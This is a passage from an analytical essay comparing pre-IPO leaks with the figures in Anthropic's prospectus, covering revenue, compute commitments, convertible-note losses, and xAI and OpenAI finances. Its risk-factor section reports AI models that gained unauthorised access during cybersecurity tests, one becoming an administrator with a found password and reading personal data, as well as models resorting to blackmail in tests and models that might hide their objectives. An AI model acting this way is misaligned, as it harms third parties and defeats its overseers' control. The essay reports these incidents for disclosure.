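| Revenue, first quarter 2026 | $4.8 billion (leak) | $4.7 billion | Confirmed |
| Revenue, second quarter | $10.9 billion (leaked forecast) | $11.6 billion | Corrected |
| Operating profit, second quarter | $559 million (leaked forecast) | $974 million | Corrected |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.8 billion (leak) | $17.0 billion | Confirmed |
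| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 11% (leak) | 15% | Corrected |
| Net revenue retention | 140% (analyst's estimate) | About 900% | Corrected |
| Compute commitments | Over $180 billion (announced) | $895.4 billion | Corrected, partly new |
| Largest known equipment lease | $36 billion (press reports) | $125.2 billion | New |
| Net loss, first half | No figure | $80.7 billion | New |
| Revenue from customers breaking Anthropic's rules | No figure | 5% to 7% | New |
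| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Not known | Demand received in October | New |

The leaks were accurate about sales and less accurate about profit. The adjusted margin, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable charges, was four percentage points better than the figure Mowshowitz had relayed from a Bloomberg report.

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. PitchBook's cautious estimate was 140%, and its upper limit was 170%. The figure in the filing means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

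Some critics had doubted that Anthropic made any profit. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, wrote in September that the company would feed profit claims to the press but never make them in writing. A month later, it reported a second-quarter profit in writing, under standard accounting rules. But that profit was smaller than the first quarter's operating loss of about $1.7 billion, and the company made another loss in the third quarter.

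The October filing gave third-quarter revenue only as 86 times that of late 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, calculated that this was about $16.9 billion. Some readers suspected that Anthropic was hiding a bad quarter. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts, and the amendment a week later supports his view. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly growth had fallen from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. Investors had 16 days to consider these figures before Anthropic priced its shares.

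*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts suspect distillation among the rule-breaking customers, meaning that competitors train their own models on Claude's answers. These customers' 5% to 7% share of revenue comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion over nine months. Anthropic therefore earns money from use it is supposed to prevent, and stricter enforcement would lower its sales.

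The Federal Trade Commission's demand covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). It is a request for information, not an accusation. The commission normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public might not have heard of this one if Anthropic had stayed private.

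### Spending promises

In late September, Reuters obtained a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that listed $518 billion of computing and infrastructure obligations. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays that these obligations were to six partners over about a decade. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the commitments or had to pay for them whether or not it used the computers. Leaks can also mislead through small errors. As The Korea Times printed it, Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gave the $518 billion as spending for the coming year, which would have been more than 100 times the company's 2025 revenue.

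Anthropic left the total for its spending commitments blank in its October filing, and journalists added up the parts differently. On the same day, Fried's article for Axios gave both $637 billion and almost $650 billion, while her colleague Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gave $750 billion. Rijo found the official total, $895.4 billion, in the November amendment. That total includes contracts signed after September, so some of the increase was new spending. In one week, for example, the stated commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

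The largest lease that Smalera found in press reports was a $36 billion deal for Google's chips. The filing revealed one equipment lease with rent of about $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. That is about $25 billion a year, more than a third of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic's customers don't commit for five years. Franzen reports that 80% of first-half revenue depended on usage, which many customers can cut quickly. If Anthropic failed to meet some of its obligations, it could also be in default on others.

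Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In 2025, according to the leaked draft, two customers had supplied nearly a quarter, so the company has become less dependent on any one buyer. But nearly half of first-half revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic and supply it. That share is only a partial answer to Senator Warren's question about sales to linked companies, because most buyers in those marketplaces are probably unconnected businesses.

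Anthropic counts marketplace sales gross, as PitchBook had expected. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $20, gross accounting shows $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while net accounting shows revenue of $80. Profit is the same either way. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year. If that category includes all the cloud companies' fees, net accounting would lower its revenue by at most 19%.

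### Why the $80.7 billion loss was not cash

Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. For example, a lender might pay $80 for a note that will convert into 20 shares.

1. When a share is worth $5, the note is worth $100, and the company records a debt of $100.
2. The share price rises to $40. The note is now worth $800, so the company records a debt of $800.
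3. The $700 increase counts as a loss in that period's accounts, although the company has paid nobody.
4. The lender converts the note. The company issues 20 shares, and the debt disappears.

The better the company does, the larger this loss becomes. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic's accounts add up as follows.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Operating expenses | −$17.0 billion |
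| Operating loss | −$0.7 billion |
| Higher value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −$72.4 billion |
| Other non-cash charges on financial instruments | −$8.7 billion |
| Everything else, probably mainly interest earned | +$1.1 billion |
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion |

Over the same six months, Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash. About $2.3 billion of its operating expenses were share-based pay and charitable charges, which used no cash. Anthropic also attributes part of the improvement to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, which may not recur.

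The loss still measures a real cost to the other shareholders. In the example, the lender gets shares worth $800 for $80, and everyone else owns a smaller part of the company. Reported losses could keep changing with the share price, because Amazon still holds notes that convert into about 1.5 billion shares. If Anthropic continues to record those notes at market value, a $10 rise in its share price would add about $15 billion to its loss.

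### Run-rate revenue

While it was private, Anthropic mostly published "run-rate" revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, collected its announcements: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. The company did not explain its method publicly. Willison quotes a formula that Reuters Breakingviews got from an unnamed source:

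run-rate revenue = 13 × usage sales in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscriptions

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost a year. A company with $100 million of usage sales in 28 days and $20 million of monthly subscriptions would therefore have a run rate of $1.54 billion ($100 million × 13 plus $20 million × 12).

Reported revenue counts only what a company has already earned. Suppose a company sells $1 million in January and its sales grow by 20% a month. By December it sells $7.4 million a month, an annual run rate of $89 million, but its revenue for the year is only $40 million. Next year's revenue will match the run rate if sales stay at December's level, but will fall well short of it if sales drop by half.

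This explains how Anthropic could announce a year-end run rate of $9 billion when its revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion. Its later announcements are also consistent with the filed accounts. Second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year, close to the $47 billion run rate announced in May. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites a July run rate above $65 billion.

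The run rates were therefore good measures of current sales, but they left out costs. PitchBook used them to estimate Anthropic's 2026 revenue at $35 billion to $44 billion. The company had already reported $33 billion by the end of September, so it will probably exceed that range.

### What SpaceX's prospectus showed about xAI

Leaks were also the main source of information about xAI's finances before SpaceX filed. They reportedly put its revenue at $107 million and its net loss at $1.46 billion for the third quarter of 2025.

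SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus revealed that Anthropic had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times PitchBook's $3.2 billion estimate of xAI's own annual sales. The deal meant that SpaceX's AI business might earn more from renting out computers than from selling its own models.

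Five months later, Anthropic's prospectus updated the figures. Payments were to reach $3.1 billion a month and total up to $120.5 billion through 2029, compared with $84.5 billion in the September draft. But SpaceX shareholders cannot count on the full sum because either company can leave the deal with 90 days' notice. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that SpaceX is also one of Anthropic's large customers.

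The public already knew about some of xAI's dealings with Elon Musk's other companies because Tesla is listed. Tesla reported selling xAI about $430 million of large batteries in 2025, and in January 2026 it disclosed its $2 billion investment in xAI. SpaceX is now listed too and must report such deals. But xAI's dealings with SpaceX have become harder to follow, because xAI is now part of SpaceX and a company's accounts leave out sales between its own divisions.

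### What outsiders can work out about OpenAI

OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, so the best public evidence comes from companies that had to report on their own dealings with it. Microsoft's accounts for July to September 2025 included a $3.1 billion reduction in net income from its OpenAI stake. Dividing by the size of the stake gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's loss for the quarter:

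$3.1 billion ÷ 27% = $11.5 billion.

But Microsoft's share before the October reorganisation was reportedly about 32.5%, and dividing by that gives a loss of $9.5 billion. The $3.1 billion is also an after-tax figure, so the loss before tax was higher. The next quarter, Microsoft recorded a $7.6 billion gain from OpenAI, mainly because the reorganisation changed the accounting value of its stake. Dividing that gain by Microsoft's share would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had made a large profit.

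Partners' accounts are more useful for learning about contracts. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion its business customers had agreed to spend, which revealed that OpenAI had committed about $280 billion to one supplier. The exhibits from Musk's lawsuit help explain old decisions but contain little about current finances.

Leaks fill some of the gaps. Smalera relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of about −122%. That implies an operating loss of about $7 billion, compared with Anthropic's loss of $1.7 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion. If leaks about OpenAI are as reliable as those about Anthropic were, the revenue figure is probably close, and the margin could be off by several percentage points without changing the comparison. A difference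 in how the two companies define operating loss could affect it more.

### Risk factors beside Anthropic's safety reports

Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. The risk factors in SpaceX's prospectus take up 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Length is poor evidence of candour, because a company that has warned about a danger is harder to sue if it happens.

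Many of the warnings repeat what Anthropic had published elsewhere. In 2025, for example, it reported that its models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Anthropic releases a safety document called a system card with each new model. Since 2026 it has also published risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. These reports assess the catastrophic risk from its AI systems, given their capabilities and safeguards. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, describes the 186-page report of August 2026, which covers three catastrophic threats: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

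Automated research is also central to Anthropic's business plan. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its competitors unless its AI can help build better AI. Investors are therefore reading about a source of profit that safety researchers see as a possible catastrophe.

The November amendment contained more recent safety information than the August report. In August, according to the same post, progress had sped up but had not reached the policy's threshold of twice the pace before AI assistance. In the amendment, filed on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules. Without the listing, Anthropic might have waited until its next risk report to tell the public.

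The prospectus also describes how four models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to avoid oversight.

Anthropic also warns in its S-1 that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights the company's admission that it might notice a large acceleration in its own development only after it had happened. The company further warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

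Readers disagree about how frank these warnings are. The website The State of AI argues that they mean more than a blog post because Anthropic made them under legal liability, whereas its earlier talk of danger helped its business. Mowshowitz thinks the company played the danger down, mentioning existential risk briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Anthropic can be held liable for false reassurance but not for excessive warning, so investors learn little from its general statements about catastrophe. They learn more from specific ones, such as the password incident and the policy threshold, because someone could later show those to be wrong.

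### Safety disclosure under AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties cover developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, whether or not they are listed. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

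| | Prospectus | Anthropic's risk reports | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Companies selling shares to the public | Anthropic, under its own policy | Large frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Harm to the investment | Catastrophic harm to anyone | Catastrophic harm to anyone |
| Accounts and contracts | Yes | No | No |
| Incidents | Those that matter to investors | Those relevant to its assessment | Critical ones, reported privately to the state |
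| Main penalty for a false statement | Investors can recover losses | SB 53's fines may apply | Up to $1 million per violation |

Most categories of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the category for models that deceive their developers excludes evaluations. The developers therefore probably didn't have to report the four models' break-ins during tests. California's public will see only anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents that qualify, starting in 2027.

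The penalties also differ greatly. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. By contrast, if a false safety statement in the prospectus came to light and pushed the shares 10% below the offer price, the 1.13 billion shares sold in the offering would lose $8.30 each, and investors could claim up to about $9.4 billion. But this money would go to shareholders, not to people the AI had harmed, and investors could claim nothing for a lie that never affected the share price.

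### The case for secrecy

A company that publishes how its safeguards work also helps people who want to get around them. A list of software flaws that a model can find is dangerous until someone fixes them, and details of a data centre's security can help spies. Competitors can copy a published training method without paying for the research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness could also make an AI race closer, leaving the leading developer less able to pause for safety. Anthropic can accept a six-week delay more easily if it has a six-month lead than if everyone knows what it knows.

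Mandatory disclosure can also make a company less candid. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic warns its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Because of that risk, its lawyers might prefer that researchers write fewer such statements.

These arguments are much stronger for withholding technical details than for withholding most of what the prospectus revealed. A competitor can't copy a training method from a revenue figure, and a thief learns little from knowing that a regulator has asked questions. A company can also say that an incident happened without explaining how to repeat it. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe what they removed and why.

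Redaction lets the company make the first decision about what is too sensitive, and the company has an interest in hiding embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. Officials or independent evaluators could check the full version in confidence, but the government would need enough technical staff to understand it, and the evaluators would need to be able to bear the risk. Franzen reports that some evaluators have made Anthropic accept unlimited liability for certain claims against them.

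### What a prospectus leaves out

Securities law requires companies to disclose what could harm an investment, so a prospectus has to cover harm to other people only if it might cost the company money. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to everyone else. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam and found no mention in the prospectus of deskilling, the loss of ability when people rely too much on AI. Some of his other examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text, didn't involve Anthropic's products, so they support a rule for the whole industry better than a new duty on one company.

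Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts more than their results.

Risk factors rarely include probabilities, so readers usually cannot tell from a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" how likely the company thinks those risks are. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, but the same warning would be accurate if he thought the chance was one in a million.

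Companies also tend to leave forecasts out of a prospectus, because the US law that protects honest predictions from lawsuits doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's private investors saw a projection of second-quarter revenue and profit before the quarter ended. The prospectus gave small investors more reliable figures about the past than the private investors had, but less information about what managers expected next.

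A prospectus can't show investors everything managers will do later. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, the company unilaterally postponed its next training run.
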